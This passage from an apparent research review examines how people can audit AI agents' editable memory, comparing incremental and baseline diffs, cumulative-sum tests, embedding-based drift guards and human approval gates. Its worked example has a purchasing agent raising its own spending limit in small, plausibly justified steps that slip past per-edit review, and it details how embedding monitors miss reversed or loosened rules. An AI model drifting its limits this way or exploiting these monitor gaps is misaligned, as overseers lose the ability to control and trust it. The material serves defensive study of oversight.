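Here $I_t$ is the purpose of the branch, $S_t$ is a summary of progress so far, and $D_t$ is a detailed account of the latest work. $S_t$ becomes the git commit message. Since the agent writes each summary partly from the previous one, an omission can carry over from one to the next. A separate log keeps every observation, thought and action, so details missing from the summaries are still available there.

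Wu and colleagues tested the system on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67.2% without the structured memory, 69.1% with only the commits and a project plan, and 80.2% with the complete memory. Adding the detailed logs and the command for retrieving them produced the largest gain, from 69.1% to 75.3%. The agent therefore gained more from access to its full record than from its own summaries. This is a reason for human auditors to want the full record too, although the experiment didn't test that because no person reviewed the histories. The complete system also made about 111 tool calls per repair, compared with 84 for the best competing method, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work.

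Shekar and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from a git store, but their agents carried lessons from one problem to different ones, while the agents in *Git Context Controller* kept track of a single long task. In a further experiment, Shekar and colleagues varied how closely a stored example resembled the new problem. The example helped only when the two were nearly identical, by 12 to 13.5 percentage points for a small model and 22.5 to 28.5 for a larger one. An office agent that handles the same few requests every week might well benefit from memory, though not because the memory is stored in git.

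Their measurements show that keeping a history takes little time and storage. With 40 lessons in the store, a git commit took about 15 milliseconds and a search about 48. The store occupied 191 kilobytes, compared with 69 for a single Markdown file. At this scale, storage is no reason to discard old versions, though a company that hosts many thousands of stores has other costs to consider.

The same team audited its history by searching every commit for the benchmark's answer field, to check that the answers hadn't leaked into the agent's notes, and found nothing. Git is good at this kind of search because the investigator knows which string to look for, which isn't the case when someone suspects that an agent's aims have shifted.

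All five planted contradictions in their merge test produced conflicts, but only because each topic had its own file. If the software names each file after a hash of its content, two contradictory lessons go into different files, and git merges them without reporting a conflict. The history of a single line can also miss a contradiction. Instead of editing line 3, the purchasing agent might add a new entry, "For urgent orders, one quote is enough." A reviewer who opens the history of line 3 will then find no change, although the new entry gives the agent a way around it.

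### State outside the store

A version history covers the store $\mathcal{M}_t$, but the agent's action also depends on the retrieval step $R$ and on the model. A developer who changes the search settings or moves the agent to a newer model can alter its behaviour without editing any entry.

The version history also excludes some of the text that directs how the agent uses its memory. In Anthropic's service, each store has a description, and a developer can attach up to 4,096 characters of instructions on how to use it in a given session. Both go into the system prompt. A developer could add "Treat the spending rules as guidelines" to the instructions, which would change how the agent reads those rules without creating a new memory version. This is a direct exception to premise 1.

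An agent may also draw on several stores. A Claude session can have up to eight, each with its own history. MemFS belongs to one agent, while Letta's *Shared memory* describes separate, organisation-owned repositories that several agents can use. If a colleague's agent adds a lenient purchasing rule to a shared repository, the office's agent can read the rule, but the history of that agent's own memory won't show the addition. Conversations and configuration are also separate from the memory repository.

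One response is to version everything the model reads. DoltHub, which makes a version-controlled database, built a prototype that does this for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The prototype saves the agent's messages, tool calls and to-do items, and the user can commit, branch and compare them. DoltHub's *Git For Context* demonstrates it on a code review. When the user asked the agent to fix one item from the review, the context grew from 64 messages to 124 and gained about 108,000 characters. The comparison listed the new messages by position, type and length, so a reader could see that one reply had added 18,140 characters but would have to open the reply to read them.

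## Comparing with the last version or with a fixed baseline

Premise 2 is that a diff makes a change visible to a reviewer. This depends on how the software measures the difference between two texts and which older version it compares against. The choice of older version matters most for drift, because a comparison with the previous version shows only the latest small step.

### Line diffs and meaning-based diffs

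A line diff, the kind that git prints, compares two versions line by line. It shows every change, even a single digit or a deleted "not", but ignores meaning. If a consolidation rewords every line, the diff contains the whole old store and the whole new one.

A meaning-based diff is an attempt to see past rewording. It uses an embedding model, a neural network that converts a text into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called an embedding. Training puts texts with similar meanings close together. If each list is an arrow from a common starting point, the usual measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows $u$ and $v$:

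$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

A program can embed the old and new text of an entry as vectors and alert a reviewer only when the cosine distance between them passes a threshold. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Both measures work with either kind of diff. An incremental diff compares a version with the one just before it, and a baseline diff compares the current version with a fixed, approved earlier one.

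### Twelve edits of 15%

In this invented example, a purchasing agent (not the office's agent) has a memory entry that reads "Ask before orders above $500." Over a year, it edits the entry 12 times, each time raising the limit by 15% and giving a plausible reason, such as higher prices or a complaint about a delay. Its reviewer accepts any edit that changes the limit by 20% or less.

| Edit | New limit | Change from the previous version | Change from the baseline |
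|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $575 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | $661 | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | $760 | 15% | 52% |
| 6 | $1,157 | 15% | 131% |
| 9 | $1,759 | 15% | 252% |
| 12 | $2,675 | 15% | 435% |

Each incremental diff shows a 15% increase, so the reviewer never objects, and by the end the agent can place orders more than five times as large as at the start without asking. A baseline diff with the same tolerance flags the second edit, when the limit has reached only $661. Only the old version used for comparison changes, so the reviewer needs no extra skill or patience.

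Lowering the tolerance for each edit has a limited effect. If the reviewer allows changes of up to 10% per edit, an agent can still bring the limit to $1,406 in 12 edits by raising it 9% each time.

A reviewer who compares each version with the last one and accepts a relative change of up to $\tau$ per edit can let the limit grow by a factor of up to $(1+\tau)^n$ over $n$ edits. With the same tolerance measured against a fixed baseline, the limit can grow by a factor of at most $1+\tau$, however many edits there are.

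### How small steps add up

The same reasoning applies to entries without a number in them, provided there is some way to measure how far an edit moves the text. Suppose every edit moves an entry by a distance $d$. If all the edits go in one direction, the entry ends up $n \cdot d$ from the baseline after $n$ edits. If the directions are random and independent, the edits partly cancel, and the typical distance is only about $\sqrt{n} \cdot d$. This follows from squaring the total. The square of a sum of steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ contains each step's own square plus a product for every pair of steps, and for independent directions those products average out to zero:

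$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_1 + \dots + s_n \rVert^2 = n d^2.$$

With $d = 0.03$ and $n = 25$, edits in one direction end up 0.75 from the baseline, while undirected edits end up about 0.15 from it. The incremental diff is 0.03 at every edit in both cases, so a reviewer can't distinguish them by step size alone but can by distance from the baseline. The gap between the two distances widens as edits accumulate. Undirected edits would need about 625 steps to get as far as 25 directed ones.

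Successive percentage changes multiply, so they must be converted to logarithms before they can be added. A 15% rise is about 0.14 in natural logarithms, and 12 such rises add up to 1.68, which corresponds to the 5.35-fold increase from $500 to $2,675. If the agent had instead raised or lowered the limit at random by steps of the same logarithmic size, the limit would typically have ended between about $308 and $811.

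These formulas hold for signed amounts and for straight-line distances, but cosine distance behaves differently. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of software that compares texts by their embeddings, gives the conversion for embeddings scaled to length 1:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos(u,v))}.$$

Cosine distance is therefore half the square of the straight-line distance. A step of 0.03 gives a cosine distance of 0.00045, while 25 such steps in one direction give about 0.27, roughly 600 times as much. Frias cites one vendor's recommended cut-off for meaningful drift, a cosine distance of 0.15. With that cut-off, an incremental check would never raise an alarm here, while a baseline check would raise one at the 19th edit.

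Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *TrajWiki*, measured both kinds of distance in a memory system for dialogue agents. The system saves each exchange as an unchangeable snapshot and links snapshots on the same subject into a chain. In a run on a benchmark of long conversations, neighbouring snapshots were about as similar in longer chains as in shorter ones, but the first and latest snapshots were less similar.

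Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of healthy, gradual change, and only a small fraction of their chains fell into the range they mark as possible drift. The result shows how much the choice of comparison matters. But the system's design produces part of it, since a snapshot is added to a chain based partly on its similarity to the latest snapshot there. The chains were also short, averaging just over two snapshots each, and the conversations were about people's lives and involved no agent whose aims could shift.

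### Keeping a running total

Factories have a similar problem when a machine slips slightly out of adjustment and no single part is bad enough to reject. In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a test for it, the cumulative sum. Applied to memory edits, it gives each edit a score $x_t$, positive if the edit loosens the agent's limits and negative if it tightens them, and keeps a running total that starts at zero:

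$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

The test raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every edit keeps occasional small changes from adding up. The floor at zero prevents a long run of strict edits from offsetting later, looser ones.

If each of the purchasing agent's edits has $x = 0.15$, with $k = 0.05$ and $h = 0.5$, then each edit adds 0.10 to the total. After five edits the total is 0.5, equal to the alarm level, and the sixth edit raises it above that level to 0.6.

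By then the limit is $1,157, so the test is slower than the baseline diff, which flagged the change at $661. But edits that cancel out don't trigger the test. If the agent raises the limit by 15% one month and lowers it by 15% the next, the total rises to 0.10 and then returns to zero.

Page judged a test by how many items it inspects, on average, before it raises an alarm. That number should be large when nothing is wrong and small when something is, but improving one usually worsens the other. Doubling the alarm level to 1 would reduce false alarms, but the purchasing agent would reach its 11th edit and a limit of $2,326 before the alarm.

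The allowance also lets some drift go undetected. Suppose the agent keeps raising the limit by 15% twice and then cutting it by 15%. The average score is 0.05, the same as the allowance, and the total never exceeds 0.20. But after 12 edits the limit is $798 and still climbing. A baseline diff would have flagged the second edit here too.

The running total does better than a baseline diff at adding up edits to different entries. If the agent loosens 12 separate rules once each, by 15%, no entry is more than 15% from its baseline, so a tolerance of 20% per entry flags nothing. A cumulative sum over the whole store raises the alarm at the sixth edit.

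All of this assumes that someone supplies the signed score. For a numerical limit, a program can calculate the change once a person has specified which direction is looser, since a higher spending limit gives the agent more freedom but a higher minimum number of quotes gives it less. A lesson such as "Skip the second quote when a supplier is reliable" has no number to compare. Embedding distance can't replace the signed score, because a distance has no sign and the total would rise whether the agent's rules got looser or stricter.

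A person could score each edit by hand, but would have to recognise a slight loosening in a small diff (premise 3). A second model could do the scoring if it were first tested on edits whose direction people had already judged. The agent that made the edit is a poor choice of scorer because it could give a plausible but wrong score, just as it could give a plausible but wrong reason in a commit message.

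*DriftGuard* is an example of a trained scorer. At every step of a task, its model gives each retrieved memory four risk scores and takes the highest as the memory's drift risk. The researchers chose a threshold on calibration runs and froze it before deployment, and the system neutralises any memory that scores above it before the agent acts. Because the model scores memories rather than edits, a cumulative sum would need the difference between an entry's scores before and after each edit. Like a fixed baseline, the frozen threshold doesn't move as the agent changes. But it applies to each memory separately, so 12 entries that each score slightly below it would all get through.

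### What a baseline costs

The most obvious drawback of a fixed baseline is reading time, because the agent's legitimate learning accumulates in the diff. Suppose an agent changes five entries a week and never changes the same entry twice. A reviewer who reads the incremental diff every Friday reads 260 changes in a year. One who reads the full baseline diff every Friday reads five changes in the first week, ten in the second and 260 in the last, or 6,890 in total. The reviewer has seen nearly all of these before and may be tempted to skim.

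Consolidation is harder to deal with because it can break the link between the old text and the new. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a model rewrote its whole memory at every step. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. One step later the memory held 122 tokens and the agent scored 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory. A reviewer reading a diff of that step would see that almost everything had gone, but not which of the lost rules had been keeping the agent from doing something.

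Zhang, Hu and colleagues' own system keeps memory as separate items, each with a permanent identifier, and merges small updates with ordinary code instead of a model. They chose this design for accuracy and cost, but it also helps reviewers. Software can match an item with its counterpart from a year ago even if other items have been added or removed, so a baseline diff stays readable for longer.

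A baseline also goes out of date, and approving a new one can hide gradual drift. Comparing with a baseline that is renewed every few edits amounts to an incremental diff with longer steps. For example, if the purchasing agent raises its limit by 3% per edit and the reviewer accepts the current store as the new baseline after every six edits, each comparison shows a rise of 19.4%. That is just inside the 20% tolerance, so the reviewer sees no reason to object. After 60 edits the limit is about $2,946, and the reviewer has approved ten baselines, each within 20% of the one before.

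The baseline must sometimes be renewed, because prices rise and jobs change. The remedy is to keep the original and compare each proposed baseline with both the original and the current one. At the second renewal, the reviewer would then see a 43% rise from the original and have to decide whether the job required it.

Even this assumes that the original still exists, so whoever approves a baseline should export a copy before the service's retention period ends.

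### Protected entries and older baselines

Reviewers have much less to read if the baseline covers only the entries that matter most, such as spending limits, rules about whose approval to seek, and the agent's description of itself. The purchasing agent might have 300 entries about suppliers and delivery times but only a dozen of these, which a reviewer can read every week without much trouble.

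The weakness is that an unprotected entry can override a protected one. The lenient rule for urgent orders in the previous section did this without altering the original line. Software would therefore have to check each new entry against the protected ones.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes such a check as part of a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). The framework marks some entries as core facts, and its write gate rejects any update that logically contradicts them. An entry saying that the agent need not ask about a $700 order would fail the check. But a true record like the earlier one about the £900 desk would pass because it contradicts no core fact, and the agent could still read it as permission.

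The gate can also be too strict. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who moves house, whose new address contradicts the old one. They say that telling drift from a legitimate update remains an open problem. With a spending limit, the text alone can't show whether the owner ordered an increase or the agent drifted into it.

Another option is to keep several baselines of different ages. At the purchasing agent's 12th edit, the limit is 15% above its value one edit ago, 52% above its value three edits ago, 131% above its value six edits ago and 435% above the original. A sudden jump in the latest edit would instead show the same large increase against every baseline. Doubling the age of each successive baseline (1, 2, 4, 8 edits and so on) keeps the number of comparisons small, since ten reach back 512 edits.

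The tolerance should then depend on the baseline's age, since harmless edits also move an entry away from its starting point. One possible rule is to allow twice the distance that undirected edits would typically cover, or $2\sqrt{n} \cdot d$. Edits in a single direction exceed that limit at the fifth edit, whatever the step size, because $n$ is greater than $2\sqrt{n}$ once $n$ is greater than 4. Random edits would sometimes exceed it too. If an entry is a single number that goes up or down at random by equal steps, five edits in a row will all go the same way once in 16 times.

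### A fixed log of what happened

A baseline can also be a record of events instead of an earlier state of the memory. The SSGM framework pairs the agent's editable memory with a log of raw observations that the software can add to but never alter. For the purchasing agent, this log would contain the message in which its owner set the limit at $500. A reviewer who checked the current limit of $2,675 against the log would find no message setting it, and could ask where it came from without having to decide how large a change is too large.

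The framework gives the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". A later summary says the user likes spicy food, and another says the user loves very spicy food, until the agent recommends wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. Each summary is a fair paraphrase of the one before it. Only a comparison with the user's original words shows that "mild" was dropped.

Lam and colleagues measure this kind of drift as the cosine distance between the current memory $M_T$, after $T$ updates, and a reference $\mathcal{K}$:

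$$\delta(M_T, \mathcal{K}) = 1 - \cos\big(E(M_T), E(\mathcal{K})\big),$$

where $E$ is a fixed embedding model. Ideally $\mathcal{K}$ would be the truth, and in practice the log stands in for it. Every $N$ updates, a process called reconciliation replays the log and corrects the memory. If each update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then the error after $T$ updates is at most $T\varepsilon$ without reconciliation, and about $N\varepsilon$ with it. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, 25 updates could add up to 0.75, but reconciling after every five would hold the error to about 0.15.

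The argument assumes that reconciliation brings the memory back to within a constant distance of the truth, which is the hard part. It also adds errors linearly, but the definition uses cosine distance, where small steps in the same direction add up faster than that. The error between reconciliations can therefore approach $N^2\varepsilon$. The bound still doesn't depend on $T$, which is the more important conclusion.

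Lam and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual, and nobody had tested it when they published it. They leave three hypotheses for others to examine, one of which is that agents with the write gate and reconciliation will drift only up to a limit, while ordinary agents will drift steadily. They also distinguish goal drift from the distortion of facts and preferences, but their formula covers only the distortion.

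Experimental evidence supports the log itself. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 build a memory of lessons from the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles, all of which it could solve without any memory. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its score fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, although the solutions were the same.

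In a larger experiment on the same kind of puzzle, the model scored 43.2% with a memory that it rewrote in place, 64.0% when it could add and delete entries but not edit them, and 76.6% with the raw records and no lessons. Repeated rewriting also tended to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, as with the lost caveat about the second-floor printer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured success at puzzles, so their results are limited evidence about changes in what an agent pursues. But the results suggest that an agent should write new summaries from the original records and not from the last summary.

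But reading the log takes time. In a small trial by Sun and colleagues, two auditors checked whether an agent's answers had support in the conversation. They were right in all 24 cases when they had the full dialogue, and in 83.3% when they had a packet of linked evidence less than a quarter as long. They were somewhat better at working out which stage of the system had failed when they had the packet, but still identified the exact stage only 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% without it. With so few cases, these figures are imprecise.

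Keeping the log doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. One test question was how a speaker named Melanie relieves stress. She had described her pottery class as therapy, and the system had kept a link to that remark. But several layers of summary had made the remark less prominent, and the agent's answer listed running, reading and the violin but not pottery.

### Why a deleted "not" can go unnoticed

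A meaning-based diff is weakest at catching a rule that has turned into its opposite. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are close together.

In one example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with its negation and with a paraphrase that human judges had rated almost identical. Across nine embedding models, similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight models scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

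That headline is an unfavourable case. Across a whole dataset, the models placed a close paraphrase nearer to the original than the negation was about 77% of the time. But a reviewer who relies on an alert needs it to catch the other 23% too.

Frias tested a deployed drift guard that raised an alarm when a rewritten instruction had a cosine distance of more than 0.4 from the original. Frias gave it 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, and it flagged none of them. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

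A lower threshold would not have fixed the guard, because a reversal usually changes only a word or two, while a faithful rewording can replace nearly every word. Across two sets of edits, Frias compared the distances for harmful edits with those for faithful rewordings. Edits that weakened "must" to "should" had the larger distance in none of the comparisons in one set and 12.5% in the other. For changed quantities, the figures were 16% and 6.7%. Chance would give 50%, and deleted constraints and negations came out slightly below that. The guard therefore did worst on weakened requirements and changed quantities, the kinds of edit that loosen a purchasing rule.

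The audit covered one deployed system and used only a few test sentences, all from one model. Some embedding models did much better than the one in the guard. The best two could usually distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. In real edits the overlap varies, and the repairs Frias tried did no better than chance on sentences from a separate source.

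Embedding models have similar trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 models on numerical details in text and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was lowest for four-digit whole numbers, where it was no better than guessing. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that similarity between measurements depended heavily on how the numbers were written. The two models they examined most closely placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. They tested lengths, weights, volumes and times, but there is little reason to expect embedding models to handle sums of money better.

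A fixed baseline helps when small differences add up, but it doesn't solve this problem because "$500" and "$2,675" may be no further apart in an embedding than "$500" and "$575". The limit still drifts as calculated, but the embedding distance doesn't show it.

Embedding comparisons can also miss contradictions within the store itself. *Agentic Context Engineering* uses embeddings to find and remove duplicate items. Frias tested a widely used filter of that type at its default setting, and it dropped a document that contradicted another between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on the embedding model. If a store holds one instruction to ask and another not to ask, such a filter could remove either as a duplicate.

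A program can extract the number from a numeric limit and compare it with the baseline. A line diff against the approved text shows when a short rule has lost a "not", but someone still has to read the diff. Embedding distance is more useful for detecting that an entry has moved to a different subject.

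## Human approval before a write, after it, or at intervals

Premise 3 is that a person who reads a diff will recognise a goal-relevant change. How likely that is depends partly on when the person reads the diff. Software can hold each change until someone approves it, apply changes immediately and let people inspect them later, or have someone review the whole store every few weeks.

### What a reviewer sees in each case

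For the edit that raised the office purchasing agent's threshold from £500 to £800, a review gate sends Priya a request on Tuesday, while the edit is still a proposal. She sees the old line and the new one, and she probably remembers the conversation behind them. The agent can't use the new threshold in later sessions until she agrees, so the edit does no harm while it waits. The drawback is that every change interrupts her, and most changes are to details like headcounts and phone numbers.

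Asking for approval early lets users catch false entries while they still remember the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that agents often store proposals the user ignored as if the user had agreed to them. A user who changed the subject ten minutes ago can tell that such an entry is false, but may not remember six months later.

Several products let the user review a memory before it is stored. Augment Code shows each draft memory in the chat panel, where the user can approve, edit or discard it. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, prompts the user for permission before it stores a memory. Since May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026), the prompt also shows whether the entry will be a personal preference or a fact visible to everyone who contributes to the project. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a standard format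 for approval requests, so that any memory product could use the same approval screen. By default, the format covers adding, deleting and merging entries but not their expiry, so a spending rule with an end date could lapse without anyone's approval.

Approval before a write doesn't have to interrupt the user. Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature of Gemini CLI, the company's command-line agent, in which a background model reads old sessions and drafts memory changes as diffs. The drafts wait in an inbox, and none takes effect until the user applies it. A user who ignores the inbox for a week misses only that week's lessons. The feature is off by default, and it doesn't cover every write, because the agent can still edit its memory files during a session to save an explicit instruction from the user.

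When inspection comes after the write, the agent uses the £800 threshold as soon as it has saved it. Letta's web app works this way. Users can open the commit history and diffs of an agent's memory, but edits take effect without waiting for anyone to review them. If someone checks every $N$ days and edits arrive evenly, an edit is in use for an average of $N/2$ days before anyone sees it, or half a week with weekly checks. Priya can review as little as she likes, or not at all.

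A periodic review compares two snapshots of the whole store. Priya would see the new threshold alongside the month's other changes, and could notice that the line about asking before spending had also been removed. Edits that were later reversed wouldn't appear. If the older snapshot is an approved baseline, the comparison also shows the combined effect of small changes. But with monthly reviews, an edit is in use for about two weeks on average before she checks it, and at five changes a week she'd have about 22 to read at once.

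### How a dream produces a second store

Snapshot review suits consolidation particularly well because a consolidation produces many changes at once. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a feature, still in research preview, that allows this kind of review.

A developer starts a dream by naming one memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. The developer also picks a model and can add instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. The service copies the store, and the model then reads the session transcripts alongside the old entries and rebuilds the copy. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns found across the sessions. A dream typically takes a few minutes to a few hours, and the developer can watch the model's reads and writes as they happen or read the transcript afterwards.

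The job never modifies the old store. When it finishes, the developer can review the new store and either delete it or attach it to future sessions, in place of the old one or alongside it. If the job fails or someone cancels it, the unfinished copy remains for inspection.

Preferring the latest value could turn Priya's one-quote exception for the £750 chairs into a general rule, as in the Memory Bank example, but a reviewer can see the change because both stores are intact. The developer can correct a bad line by hand before using the new store, so the reviewer doesn't have to reject the rest. Running the dream again with an instruction to fix that line would probably not work, because Anthropic warns that instructions aimed at particular sentences generally have no effect.

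The agent keeps working during a review, and anything it writes to the old store after the job has copied that store probably won't be in the new one. A reviewer who takes a week then has a week of entries to carry across, which gives developers a reason to accept the result quickly. They can also skip the review. Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), describes a choice between automatic updates and review before the changes take effect.

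Letta's background subagents edit a separate working copy of the memory and merge their changes without anyone's approval. For larger reorganisations, Letta's software first backs up the memory, then splits large files and merges duplicates, aiming for 15 to 25 focused files. Reviewers can best check the result by comparing it with the backup, since almost any line may have moved.

The two designs are technically close. Letta's working copy could wait for approval, and a short program could attach every new store that a dream produces. They differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts. Letta's agent starts using the new memory, while an agent on Anthropic's service keeps using the old one.

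### What happened when developers approved memory changes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, studied how developers supervise the memory of coding agents, first through interviews and then with their own system. They interviewed 12 developers who regularly use such agents on several projects, and reviewed each person's logs, configuration files and stored memory with them. Eleven rarely inspected individual entries, and ten checked memory only when results went wrong. One developer opened the list of memories and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of past runs. All 12 wanted the agent to ask before writing to memory.

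These developers mostly did not inspect entries after the write. Waiting for bad results works for an entry that breaks the code, but less well for a goal-relevant change. If an order arrives on time at a reasonable price, Priya has no reason to look into it and find that the agent skipped the second quote.

With MemoSync, the developer reviews memory as part of each request. Before the agent starts, the developer goes through proposed new entries, entries from other projects that might be worth bringing over, and old entries that look stale or contradictory. Nothing enters the store without approval. The developer then confirms which entries the agent will use for the request. The agent cites the entries it is following as it works, and the developer can stop it at any citation. Afterwards, a separate run of the model checks whether the agent followed each entry. In the paper's example,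 this check finds that the agent recorded a price of $12.50 as 12.5, despite a stored rule to keep all prices in whole cents.

In the experiment, 132 people each used a coding agent to build two rental websites over four sessions. The researchers assigned 44 people each to MemoSync, automatic memory, and a text file that both the participant and the agent could edit. People with automatic memory saw a summary of what the agent had stored and could ask for changes in the chat.

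| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored and wanted content | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Monitoring accuracy (content) | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Gap between believed and actual use of entries, in points on a 1–5 scale | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Score on the coding tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Monitoring actions per person | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

MemoSync's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant in every row. People who used it also made about 25 changes or approvals each, while users of the alternatives averaged fewer than one. The researchers still detected no difference in working time or reported workload, and their tests ruled out a workload difference larger than medium-sized. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra checking didn't feel burdensome because the system showed developers each change, so they didn't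 have to remember to look for it. The shared file gave people the most direct access to memory but produced the worst match, apparently because they lost track of the file as it grew.

The first two rows need careful interpretation. Participants rated how well every stored entry matched on a scale from 1 to 5 after each session, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages, so 88.0% corresponds to about 4.5 out of 5. People may rate an entry more favorably if they approved it themselves. The questionnaire also listed only what the agent stored, so the ratings don't account for anything it failed to save.

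Monitoring accuracy has a more serious weakness, because someone who simply trusted the agent would have got a perfect score. People rated how completely the agent remembered each entry, and the right answer was always 5 because the agent had stored every listed entry in full. The third row is better evidence that people knew what was happening, because it compares their beliefs with a separate model's assessment of the finished code.

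An entry can also have the right content but the wrong scope, as when the agent applies one project's rule to every project. When the researchers scored content and scope together, MemoSync's match was 69.0%, significantly better than the shared file's 50.0% but not significantly better than automatic memory. Both websites were rental services built with the same technology, so applying one site's rule to the other seldom caused trouble, and explicit scopes had little chance to help.

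Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. Some caught problems they would otherwise have missed. One left the agent working while they wrote a paper, and came back to a warning that it hadn't followed one of the entries. Another saw the agent cite a wrong entry and stopped it immediately. In the second half of the week, six of the nine let the agent run for longer stretches. Participants also wanted fewer confirmations. One said a plainly stated preference about how to name variables should go into memory without confirmation.

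The experiment is encouraging about everyday mistakes but provides little evidence about premise 3. The whole study took a median of 131 minutes, including the questionnaires, and it didn't test whether participants would approve a planted entry that was false or shifted gradually. A good match shows that people liked what was in the store, but not that they would have refused a harmless-looking change to the agent's limits. The results also can't isolate the effect of approval, since only MemoSync users had the citations, the choice of entries and the audit.

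### Whether approval becomes routine clicking

Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from coding agents that ask for permission to run commands, because agents have done this for much longer than they have asked about memory writes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the usual account, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

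Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands.

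Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default. The testers were probably less careful than usual because they had no project of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that the automatic check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

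In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are presumably safe. It is more revealing that, by Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. People seem to skip approval more often as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, so some of them may be watching the work instead of approving it in advance.

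*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

Other evidence suggests that people read more carefully than this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and still let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.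 They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study deserved suspicion, whereas Anthropic hid a single dangerous command among routine ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. A purchasing agent's memory resembles Anthropic's test in that bad edits are probably rare, but its entries are ordinary sentences, like Yan's prompts.

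Developers' own accounts fall in between. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. But 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Every memory change is a kind of write, but people probably don't put a reworded note in the same category as a deleted folder.

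### How far this applies to memory

Memory approvals are less frequent than command approvals and better presented. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, while an office agent might change five memory entries a week. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and ranks diffs and written plans as the most informative to show a reviewer, and a raw one-line command as the least. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those users must simply have wanted a different plan, but the rejections still show that people read the plans.

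The disadvantage is that a bad memory edit rarely looks bad. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous, whereas "Skip the second quote when a supplier is reliable" sounds sensible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that a reviewer may need information from outside an agent's action to judge it. For a memory edit, that information may lie in another entry, in the conversation that led to the edit, or in the tools the agent will have next month. None of the studies of approval prompts measured how often people catch this sort of edit.

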